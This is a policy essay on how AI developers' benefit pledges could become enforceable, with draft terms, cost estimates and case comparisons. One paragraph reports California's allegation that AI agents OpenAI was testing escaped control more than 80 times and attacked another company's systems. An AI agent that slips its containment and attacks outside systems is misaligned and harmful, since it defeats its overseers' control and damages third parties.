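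A $1 million penalty is tiny for these companies. Anthropic's operating expenses in the first nine months of 2026 were roughly $35 billion, or about $1 million every 11 minutes. Many violations could cost a developer more, and a public finding that it had ignored its own safety rules would probably hurt it more than the fine.

The company can also change its framework, but according to PolicyRisk, it must publish any material change, with a short explanation, within 30 days. A developer can therefore still drop a commitment, as long as it does so publicly.

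### How California used OpenAI's public assurances

California sued OpenAI in November 2026, after AI agents that the company was testing attacked another company's systems. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and a nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The unfair competition law also covers business practices that break other statutes, so the state could still raise SB 53 as part of that claim.

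The attorney general compares what OpenAI told the public with what it did. OpenAI had said that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, in secure environments that the models could not escape. The state alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs, did not follow its own internal policies, and admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It argues that OpenAI therefore misled its customers and the wider public, but it still has to prove these allegations.

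California does not need to show that OpenAI had a contract with anyone. It has also named both the OpenAI Foundation and the company as defendants, but the company is not a party to the 2025 memorandum.

The attorney general could make a similar case if OpenAI announced that 200,000 scientists were using its free plan when only 50,000 were. But sincere promises, such as the foundation's statement that it "expects to invest at least $1 billion", would be much harder to challenge, as they are under other laws against misleading the public.

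### A publish-and-comply rule for benefit pledges

SB 53's method could cover such promises about the future. A state could require every large developer to publish a plan stating what it will give, to whom and by when, and to report its progress each year. If the developer fell short, the attorney general could seek a penalty. The duty would come from the statute, so a company could not escape it by adding a disclaimer like Moderna's.

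Legislators would have to change two parts of SB 53 to make this work. Its $1 million maximum penalty is tiny compared with the OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion commitment, so the penalty would have to grow with the amount unpaid. The rule on changes would also have to be stricter, because the current version would let OpenAI replace a $200-a-month plan for scientists with a $20 plan if it posted a short explanation. A better rule would let a company reduce its offer to new applicants but not to people it had already accepted.

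The harder problem is that companies might promise less. Suppose a developer is considering announcing $1 billion of free access for schools, and sees a 60% chance that it will still want to pay when the time comes. The promise costs it $600 million on average if it can back out freely, but the full $1 billion if the promise is legally binding. A company that valued the resulting goodwill at $800 million would therefore make only the non-binding promise.

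Whether the public loses depends on what the company does instead. If it makes a binding promise of $600 million, schools get the same amount on average and can plan around it. If it promises nothing, schools lose $600 million on average. The binding promise might also earn more goodwill per dollar, because people would have a reason to believe it.

Enforcement would also fall hardest on the companies that volunteer the most. A developer that published a plan to "share the benefits of AI broadly" could hardly break it, while one that promised a million free accounts in Kenya could face a penalty for supplying 900,000. SB 53 limits this problem for safety by specifying subjects that every framework must address. A benefit law could require every plan to include an amount and a date, but a company could still choose a very small amount. To prevent that, legislators would have to set a minimum,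 which would make the plan more like a tax.

Leaving pledges unenforced can also do harm. The FTC alleged in the N-Data case that if companies could ignore licensing promises, others would become less willing to develop standards or rely on them. A school that has seen free offers withdrawn may similarly refuse the next one, even if the company intends to honour it. Neither patent case shows which effect is larger.

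### Who pays for data-centre electricity

In March 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). They agreed to build, bring or buy the electricity their data centres need and to pay "the full cost of their energy and infrastructure, no matter what". According to a fact sheet quoted in Power Magazine, they will pay for the power and equipment that utilities provide for them "whether they use the electricity or not". They also promised to invest in local jobs and to help prevent blackouts with their backup power.

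Strand Consult's *Big Tech Pays for Power* describes the ratepayer protection pledge as non-binding. In July, 23 state governors and 187 utilities and data-centre developers also signed it, according to Tom's Hardware's *President Trump expands AI data center 'ratepayer protection pledge'* (2026).

This pledge spares the public a cost but does not share any gain. When a utility builds a power line for a data centre and spreads the cost across all its customers, households pay for something they do not use. A company that pays for the line itself leaves those households roughly as well off as before. The pledge also mentions lowering electricity costs in the long term, but the seven companies committed to no amount or date. The pledge is therefore a poor substitute for a benefit pledge, but a good example of a voluntary promise that regulators have also turned into a legal duty.

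In Ohio that duty came first. On 9 July 2025 the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio ordered the utility AEP Ohio to adopt a special tariff for data centres (PUCO 2025). A tariff is a set of regulator-approved prices and terms that applies to every customer of a given type. This one covers new data centres larger than 25 megawatts (MW) and existing ones that expand by more than that.

A data centre reserves a certain capacity, and the utility builds enough equipment to supply it. Under the new terms the customer must pay for at least 85% of the reserved capacity, even if it uses less. Vorys, a law firm, notes that the earlier minimum was 65%. Suppose a company reserves 100 MW but uses only 40 MW, and the monthly charge for capacity is $10 per kilowatt (an invented price, to keep the sums simple):

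| Terms | Capacity the company pays for | Monthly charge |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 40 MW | $400,000 |
| Earlier 65% minimum | 65 MW | $650,000 |
| New 85% minimum | 85 MW | $850,000 |
| The 2026 pledge, read literally | 100 MW | $1,000,000 |

The minimum charge rises in steps during a data centre's start-up period of up to four years, and the contract then runs for at least eight more. A company that leaves early can owe three years of minimum charges, as JD Supra's *Regulating the Surge* explains. In the example, that would be $30.6 million. Companies without strong credit ratings or plenty of cash must also put up more collateral, which AEP Ohio can collect if they go bankrupt.

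These terms protect other customers well but not completely. Those customers could still have to pay the remaining 15% and the cost of equipment that outlasts the contract. The 2026 pledge is more ambitious in wording, but a household in Columbus could not use it to challenge a bill.

Four of the companies that signed the pledge had opposed Ohio's settlement. Ohio Consumers' Counsel's *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta backed an alternative that would have moved more costs onto households. The office is not neutral, because it represents residential customers and helped negotiate the settlement, but the alternative's terms support its description. News From The States reports that the alternative would have raised the threshold to 50 MW, lowered the minimum bills and made it easier to leave.

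The companies proposed instead to treat data centres like other large users of electricity. There is some logic to that, since a steel mill that reserves 100 MW and then closes leaves the same unused power lines behind. The commission answered that data centres carry risks that affect their whole industry at once. If demand for AI fell sharply, many of them could cut their electricity use in the same year.

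Other states have considered similar terms. Dominion's Virginia utility proposed 14-year contracts for large customers, with an exit fee for those that leave early, according to EPRI (2025), an electricity research institute. Such a tariff applies to every large data centre in the utility's area, including those of companies that never signed the White House pledge.

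## Why some promises held, and terms that would bind an AI developer

The operator of a data centre in Ohio knows what it will owe if it leaves its electricity contract early. Few of the companies that promised public benefits faced such a definite consequence for breaking their promises.

| Promise | What the company owed, and to whom | What it received | Who pays | Who can enforce it | Penalty | Result |
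|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T, 1913 | An end to buying rivals, and long-distance connections for independents | Relief from an antitrust threat | Independents, through tolls and surcharges | Justice Department | None stated | Few connections, and purchases resumed |
| Verizon, 1993 | Broadband "up to" 45 Mbps across its New Jersey territory | Freedom over prices | Customers | State board | No fixed amount | A weaker duty in 2014 |
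| National Semiconductor, 1994 | $1,000 patent licences for any manufacturer | A place in the Ethernet standard | Patent owner | FTC | $11,000 per violation of the final order | A later owner broke it, and the FTC restored it |
| Chile's auctions, from the 1990s | Working payphones in listed villages | Subsidies and licences | Government | Government | No subsidy until the phones worked | About 6,000 places served |
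| Telkom, 1997 | 2.69 million new lines, mostly for poorly served areas | A five-year monopoly | Callers | Regulator | R450 to R900 a line | Over 99% installed, about 2 million lines lost |
| Brazil's and India's levies | A share of revenue, for a government fund | Nothing directly | Companies and their customers | Government | None for a government that did not spend | Most of Brazil's money and half of India's went unspent on telecoms |
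| Comcast, 2011 | $9.95 broadband for poor families with schoolchildren | Merger approval | Comcast | FCC | None for low take-up | Kept and extended |
| Royal Mail, 2011 Act | Letters on time at one price, for every address | No subsidy | People who buy stamps | Ofcom | Fines, £21 million at most so far | Repeatedly late |
| Charter, 2016 | Broadband past 145,000 New York addresses | Merger approval | Charter | State commission | About $92 an address, later $2,800 | Far behind until a new deal in 2019 |
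| SoftBank, 2016 | Twice as many British jobs at Arm | A successful takeover | SoftBank | Takeover Panel | Court order | Roughly kept, with cuts soon afterwards |
| Moderna, 2020 | No patent claims against rival vaccine makers in the pandemic | Goodwill | Moderna | Rivals, as a defence in court | Loss of the patent claim | Withdrawn after 17 months |
| American rural auction, 2020 | Broadband for 5.2 million homes and businesses | Up to $9.2 billion | Telephone customers | FCC | At most 15% of the support | FCC approved about $6 billion |
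| EP Group, 2024 | Six-day first-class post at one price, and limits on dividends | Control of Royal Mail | EP Group | Business secretary | Court order | Too early to judge |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Staff, models and support for its foundation | No legal challenge to its restructuring | OpenAI | California's attorney general | For a court to decide | Too early to judge |
| Anthropic, 2026 | 5% of its shares, for a fund it owns | Goodwill | Stockholders | Nobody outside the company | None | Shares moved, no known payments |

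### What the kept promises had in common

In Chile and at Arm, outsiders could count what the company owed, and someone other than the company had the power to check it. New York could also count Charter's addresses, but New Jersey had no minimum speed to hold Verizon to.

Measuring service wasn't enough by itself. Royal Mail's performance is the best measured of any company in the table, but it keeps missing its targets, probably because paying Ofcom's fines has been easier than fixing the service. Charter's first penalty was also too small to matter. Chile avoided the problem by withholding the subsidy until the phones worked. The FCC, by contrast, paid large American telephone companies every year, and many rural addresses still went without the promised service.

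Two cases do not fit the pattern well. Comcast faced no penalty for low take-up but kept its programme going for years after the duty expired because the programme served its own interests. Telkom had a precise target and almost met it, but the public gained little because the target measured lines installed instead of lines in use.

These cases don't prove that any particular term causes companies to perform. The selection leans towards disputes, since a promise that a company keeps rarely produces a court ruling or an audit. The duties also differed in difficulty. A payphone is much cheaper and simpler to provide than a rural broadband network, so Chile might have done well even under worse terms. The cases are better evidence of how a promise can fail, because the orders and audits often show exactly which gap in the terms the company used.

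### Where AI differs from telephones and the post

Once a telephone company has built a line, another call costs it almost nothing. An AI developer doesn't need to build a line, but every answer uses chips and electricity, so there is no limit to what a promise of unlimited free use could cost. Developers already ration free use. Dennis and colleagues found that in January 2025 Google allowed 50 free requests a day to its Gemini 1.5 Pro model through its programming interface. A legal duty would need an allowance too, which would be easy to draft. AI is easier in one way, because an unused account costs almost nothing, while Telkom wasted billions of rand on lines that it later disconnected.

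The best AI model changes within months, but this also affects only how the duty is drafted. The FCC can raise the level of universal service, but it did not require carriers to offer broadband in return for support until 2011. An AI developer's duty needs a standard that rises automatically, such as a limit on how many months the version it provides to the public can lag behind its best product.

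Safety is a bigger difference. No telephone regulator had to ask whether a village's payphone was too dangerous to connect, but developers hold back some models because people could misuse them. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, a paper from the University of Oxford, build this into their definition of benefit sharing, which covers fair access to AI's gains "under conditions of safety". Their framework has three pillars:

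- redistribution of economic gains
- technology transfer and help for countries to build their own capacity
- non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities

The last of these limits the second. A developer can close an account that someone misuses, but it cannot recall a model it has handed over. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025), a companion piece, suggests open licences with safeguards. It also suggests licences whose terms vary by country, as drug companies have offered for some medicines. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, with wider release for models shown to be safe.

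Making safety a condition from the start is sensible, because a duty that ignored it would fail the first time a model proved dangerous. But the Oxford definition does not specify who decides what is safe, and a company that decided alone could escape an expensive duty by citing a risk. Safety concerns therefore weaken the comparison with telephones for the most capable models, while for models that have been on general sale for months they mostly affect how the duty is worded.

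The biggest weakness in the comparison with universal service obligations is that many of the intended beneficiaries of AI pledges live outside the country that could enforce them. Royal Mail's customers can complain to their MP, but the staff of a clinic in Kenya have no elected representative in California who could press a developer there to keep its promise. In *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI*, Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues (2026) asked the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, to establish "enforceable guarantees" of safe and durable access to AI. The G7 has no court, so each member would have to write the guarantee into its own law.

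A contract is a more practical route. If Kenya's health ministry signed an agreement with OpenAI that sent disputes to arbitration, the ministry could ask an American court to enforce any award it won, under a 1958 treaty that more than 170 countries have joined. But a contract protects only countries with enough bargaining power to get one.

Telkom accepted its duty in return for a monopoly, which no government could offer an AI developer without doing great harm. A duty on only one developer would also let its rivals undercut it, as MCI undercut AT&T. But competition makes an auction possible and lets another company take over if one fails. There may be fewer serious bidders than the number of AI companies suggests. In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) name Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the dominant builders of the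 models that other companies' products run on. Competition therefore weakens the case for copying the old monopoly bargain, but not the case for a duty on every large developer.

### Terms for a pledge of money or shares

A company could adopt these terms voluntarily, or a government could require them in exchange for an approval:

1. **Transfer.** On a stated date, the company gives a stated number of shares to a trust. The company cannot take them back, and neither it nor its founders can rewrite or dissolve the trust.
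2. **Trustees.** The company appoints one of seven. The other six have had no job, shares or business with it for five years, and outside bodies listed in the trust deed nominate their successors.
3. **Payout floor.** The trust pays out at least 1% of its assets in its first year. The minimum rises by one percentage point a year until it reaches 5%.
4. **Accounts.** The trust publishes audited accounts every year, with the amount, recipient and country of each grant.
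5. **Enforcers.** The state attorney general can sue, and so can two charities named in the deed, one of them based in a low-income country. The trust pays the charities' reasonable legal costs.
6. **Remedy.** If the trust pays out too little, the missing money goes to a list of backup charities within 90 days. Trustees who miss the minimum two years in a row lose their seats.
7. **Later owners and disclaimers.** The promise binds anyone who takes over the company, and no general disclaimer in a press release or prospectus applies to it.

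Zinner reported that the shares held by Anthropic's fund closed at $88.91 on 20 November, which made the fund's 846.8 million shares worth $75.3 billion. At that price, the floor would require $753 million in the first year and about $3.8 billion a year once it reached 5%, or slightly less as the trust sold shares.

Anthropic will pay no dividends, according to Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, so the trust would have to raise this money by selling shares. Selling 5% of the fund's holding over a year would put about 42 million shares on the market, less than 4% of the number in Anthropic's public offering. That is unlikely to depress the price much. A trust that sold 5% of its remaining shares every year would still have about 36% of its original shares after 20 years.

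The same terms can bind a cash pledge if they specify a payment schedule instead of a number of shares. The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion commitment could become $2.5 billion a year for ten years, with a slower start while the foundation hires staff.

Charities need a right to sue because an attorney general may have other priorities or may want the company to stay in the state. A claim can also fail because it is filed too late, as Elon Musk's case against OpenAI did. Delaware lets a written contract involving at least $100,000 set a deadline of up to 20 years for claims, and the deed should set the full 20 years.

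A company that makes an irrevocable gift to a trust cannot change the trust's purpose if it becomes pointless. American courts can already change a charitable trust's purpose when the original one becomes impossible or wasteful, and it is safer to leave that power with a judge than with the donor.

Anthropic could write the same terms into its fund's governing agreement without turning the fund into a charity, but the agreement would also have to remove Anthropic's power to amend them.

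### Terms for an access pledge

An access duty needs more detail, because the company keeps control of the thing it has promised:

1. **Who qualifies.** Every adult in the listed countries with a local mobile number, plus schools, clinics and libraries that share accounts. A body that earns nothing from sign-ups checks eligibility.
2. **Which model.** It must score at least as high as the company's best generally available model did six months earlier, on tests that an independent evaluator chooses.
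3. **Usage allowance.** Each person can send 300,000 tokens a month and receive another 300,000, at the same speed as the company's cheapest paid plan. Tokens are the fragments of words that developers use to measure use.
4. **Price limit.** The price is no more than 2% of average monthly income per person in the user's country.
5. **Safety exception.** The company can suspend a model immediately, but an independent panel decides within 30 days whether the suspension continues.
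6. **Checks.** Researchers run test accounts that the company cannot identify, and the company publishes the number of active users in each country.
7. **Penalty.** The company pays $10 a month for each qualifying person it fails to serve. The money buys the same allowance from another developer.
8. **Changes.** The duty lasts five years, with a review after two. Any cut needs the enforcer's consent and takes effect for existing users only after 12 months.

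Suppose a company's best model scores 80 on the evaluator's tests in January and its new one scores 90 in July. The model it supplies under the duty in July must score at least 80. The company could use the January model or a newer, smaller one that is cheaper to run. A minimum score avoids the vagueness of OpenAI's term "frontier models" without tying the duty to a product that will soon be obsolete.

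The test accounts, modelled on the letters that researchers post to measure Royal Mail's performance, would show whether the developer was giving these users slower or worse answers. Ramzanali and Wheeler propose a similar protection for startups that build products on a developer's models, a ban on unjust discrimination in price, speed or quality.

Libraries and clinics are on the list because a free account is useless to someone without a device. *From foodbanks to AI banks*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites Britain, where the government put internet access in public libraries and in 2020 gave people a right to request a basic broadband connection. Discounted "social tariffs" for poorer households followed. A right to request suits broadband because a company has to build each connection. Automatic eligibility would be better for AI, since Comcast's paperwork kept many poor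 families out.

The safety exception is the term most open to abuse. The company should have to show the panel its evidence within a week of suspending a model and, in the meantime, supply the best model the panel considers safe. Each exception should lapse after 90 days unless the panel renews it. If the company is still selling the suspended model to customers in the same country, the panel should presume that safety is not the real reason for the suspension.

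The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, could do the panel's job. *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (OpenAI, 2026) asks the government to make CAISI the main federal institution for the safety of the most advanced AI. CAISI has relevant expertise, but the Commerce Department also runs US export controls, so CAISI would not be neutral about which countries get access. A panel with members from several countries' safety institutes would be slower to set up but harder for one government to control.

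### What the access duty would cost

Dennis and colleagues calculated that in January 2025, sending a million tokens to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's best models, and receiving a million back cost about $18. At that price, the allowance of 300,000 tokens each way costs $5.40 a month. It covers about ten answers a day of 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words) each.

The estimates below assume that a million people each use their whole allowance and that the company's cost equals its list price.

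| Monthly allowance | Cost per person per month | Cost per million users per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tokens each way | $1.80 | $21.6 million |
| 300,000 tokens each way | $5.40 | $64.8 million |
| 1 million tokens each way | $18.00 | $216 million |
| A ChatGPT Plus subscription, at its January 2025 price | $20.00 | $240 million |

The real cost could be much lower, because most people would not use their full allowance and list prices include any margin the company earns. Dennis and colleagues also found that prices per token were falling rapidly.

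The cost also rises because a chatbot rereads the earlier part of a conversation each time it replies, which adds to the tokens sent. Many newer models also write long reasoning that the user never sees. Received tokens account for $15 of the $18, so a model that wrote two hidden tokens for every visible one would raise the monthly cost from $5.40 to $14.40. The company should not be able to count hidden tokens against the user's allowance, because it could then shrink the service without changing the stated allowance.

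User payments would cover part of the cost. The 2% price limit comes from the United Nations Broadband Commission's target for affordable basic internet. Dennis and colleagues put $18 at about 9% of monthly economic output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. With output as a rough measure of income, the limit is about $4 a month in India and $2.10 in Ethiopia. The company would then have to cover about $17 million a year per million users in India and $39 million in Ethiopia.

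Covering a million users would be a small burden for a leading developer. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%. If revenue continued at that rate for a year, the $64.8 million cost of covering a million users would be about 0.1% of it. Covering a hundred million users would cost nearly $6.5 billion, or almost 90% of adjusted operating profit. A duty on that scale would need a much smaller allowance, contributions from several developers or public money.

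These figures also explain the $10 penalty. If a company left 100,000 people without service for six months, it would save about $3.2 million and owe $6 million. The penalty would have to change with the cost of the service, because a company could save money by not providing the service if the cost rose above $10 per person per month.

### When a government has something to trade

A company has the most reason to accept terms like these just before it gets something it wants.

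| Moment | What the government can offer | Who should enforce the promise | Penalty that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger review | Permission to close the deal | The regulator, through a court order | A payment for each person not served, set above the cost of serving them |
| Charity conversion | An agreement not to challenge it | Attorney general and named charities | A court-ordered transfer of the missing money or shares |
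| Public contract | Revenue | The agency that signs, with help from whistleblowers | Withheld payments and exclusion from the next contract |
| Land and power | Public land, tax breaks and grid connections | City or state, and local groups that sign the agreement | Repayment of the tax break, backed by a bank guarantee |

Merger review is less promising for AI than Comcast's case suggests. The FCC could ask for cheap broadband because it was judging whether the deal served the public interest. Most American technology mergers go to the FTC or the Justice Department, which judge whether a deal would harm competition. A promise of free access for Ethiopian schools would not fix that harm, so a company could refuse to make one and would probably win in court.

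Charity conversion works well for pledges of shares, because the attorney general is protecting assets that already belong to a charity. California and Delaware have used most of their bargaining power over OpenAI, but they would regain some if the foundation ever wanted to give up control of the board.

A public contract avoids most doubts about whether a promise is legally binding. The government pays for a service, and the company agrees in return to offer schools or clinics the same service at a set price. If the company knowingly sends the government false claims for payment, the False Claims Act allows damages of three times the government's loss. A whistleblower can bring the case and keep part of the money.

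Developers will repeatedly need land and power. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has committed to pay roughly $800 billion for computing, and much of that will go into data centres that need sites, permits and electricity. The need for repeated approvals should encourage a developer to keep its promises, as it did Comcast. But the company that applies for the permit is often a cloud provider or a landlord, so the developer would have to sign the agreement too.

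The US Constitution also limits what a local government can demand. The Supreme Court has held that conditions on a building permit must relate to the project's effects and be roughly proportional to them. A county could ask a data centre's developer to pay for a new road or water main, but it probably could not make the permit depend on providing free chatbots in Kenya. It has more freedom to attach conditions to a tax break, because the company can decline it.

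Congress may also have something to trade. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, records that OpenAI published its blueprint for a federal framework the same week Sam Altman met congressional leaders. If the largest developers want a single set of national rules, Congress could include an access duty in the law that creates them, which it failed to do for AT&T in 1921.

Governments often accept weaker commitments from companies than they could get. Courts cannot enforce a moral commitment like the White House's accord with AI companies. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects that the accord lets the companies define the scope of their own oversight.

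### The case for a tax instead

A tax is simpler. It covers companies that would never make a pledge, and governments already have agencies to collect it. Nobody has to negotiate a separate deed for each developer or test whether a model is six months behind. Dennis and colleagues suggest that governments could tax AI profits and spend the proceeds on foreign aid, which would use existing institutions.

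They also identify the plan's main weakness, which is that voters who won't pay for foreign aid now may not agree to send AI revenue abroad either. Only five of 31 rich countries met the United Nations aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023. Brazil's telecom levy shows that a government can end up spending money on other things even when the law sets its purpose.

Timing also matters, because a profit tax raises little while companies earn thin margins, whereas a gift of shares captures some of the profits investors expect in the future. If all of Anthropic's adjusted operating profit were taxable, the 21% federal rate would raise about $1.6 billion a year, less than half of what a 5% payout from its fund would provide. Noema's *Here’s How To Share AI’s Future Wealth* also argues that ownership should be spread early, because political resistance tends to undermine large-scale redistribution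 later.

A tax is still the better way to raise large sums at home, if a legislature will pass one. Binding terms are more useful for promises that companies have already made, especially to people abroad. The two can work together, provided that a pledge never exempts the company from later taxes. Otherwise a developer could give away a few billion dollars now to avoid a much larger tax bill.

### Whether duties would protect the largest companies

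AT&T used the promise of universal service to argue for a monopoly, and a binding duty to share AI's benefits could also help the companies it was meant to restrain. A large developer can afford lawyers, test accounts and free service for a million people, but a startup may not be able to. Free accounts from one company could leave a local competitor in Nairobi with no customers.

The simplest protection is to apply the duty only to companies above a certain size, as California's safety law does with its strictest rules. The government should also not offer anything in return that keeps competitors out. *AI Neutrality* (2026) explains that this matters beyond chatbots because companies that build applications depend on a healthy market for the underlying models.

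Another approach is to give the allowance to people and let them choose the provider. Špecián and Špeciánová (2025), in *Universal Basic AI Access*, argue for a public policy to ensure equitable access to the most advanced generative AI. Frazier (2026), in *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems*, proposes a detailed plan for the United States. The Treasury would buy tokens in bulk from certified developers, and every American would get a monthly allowance of them to spend with any of those developers. Frazier prefers this to Altman's proposal to give each citizen a slice of OpenAI's computing power, which would leave one company in control.

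Frazier's plan answers the worry about entrenchment better than a duty on each developer would, but it is expensive. An allowance of $5.40 a month for each of 340 million Americans would cost about $22 billion a year. He suggests paying for it with a levy on large developers or money redirected from the Universal Service Fund. Spending that fund's entire $8 billion a year on the allowance would cover only about 123 million people and end its support for rural networks, schools and clinics. The levy on developers is therefore more realistic.

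Certification could bring the old problem back if large developers persuaded officials to set standards that only they could meet. To avoid the false claims that plagued Lifeline, the Treasury should pay only for tokens that people use, but it would still have to watch for automated accounts.

### Access as political leverage

A government that can enforce an access duty can also threaten to suspend it. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful countries could use benefit sharing to pressure weaker ones into adopting policies against their own interests. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, note that rivalry between the United States and China already influences who receives AI's benefits.

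*Sharing the AI Windfall* argues that the American government could use this leverage for good, offering money or monitored access to advanced models to persuade other countries to join a coalition on safe AI development. Such a deal might reduce serious risks, and a country could reasonably accept it. But a clinic cannot plan around a service that depends on how its government votes at the United Nations. If the American government wants to bargain with access, it should offer access beyond what the developer already owes.

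An official who alone can enforce a duty also has leverage at home, and could ignore violations by a friendly company while pursuing a critic over small ones. The draft terms reduce this risk by fixing who qualifies, letting more than one party sue over a share pledge, and using penalties to buy service for users instead of sending the money to the government. An access pledge should also name a second enforcer, such as a consumer group or the health ministry of a country that receives the service.

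No contract can require an American company to break American law. If Congress or the president banned AI exports to a country, the developer would have to stop providing service there, whatever it had promised. The pledge could require the company to give health or education charities in that country an amount equal to the cost of the lost service, but sanctions might block that too.

Giving the country a copy of an older model before any dispute begins would protect it better. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes public infrastructure, starting with India's national supercomputers, that would host shared models for partner countries. A developer could place a year-old model there under licence, and clinics could keep using it if their accounts stopped working. This would work only for models that the safety panel considered safe to release permanently, and the host country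 would have to pay for the computers that run them.
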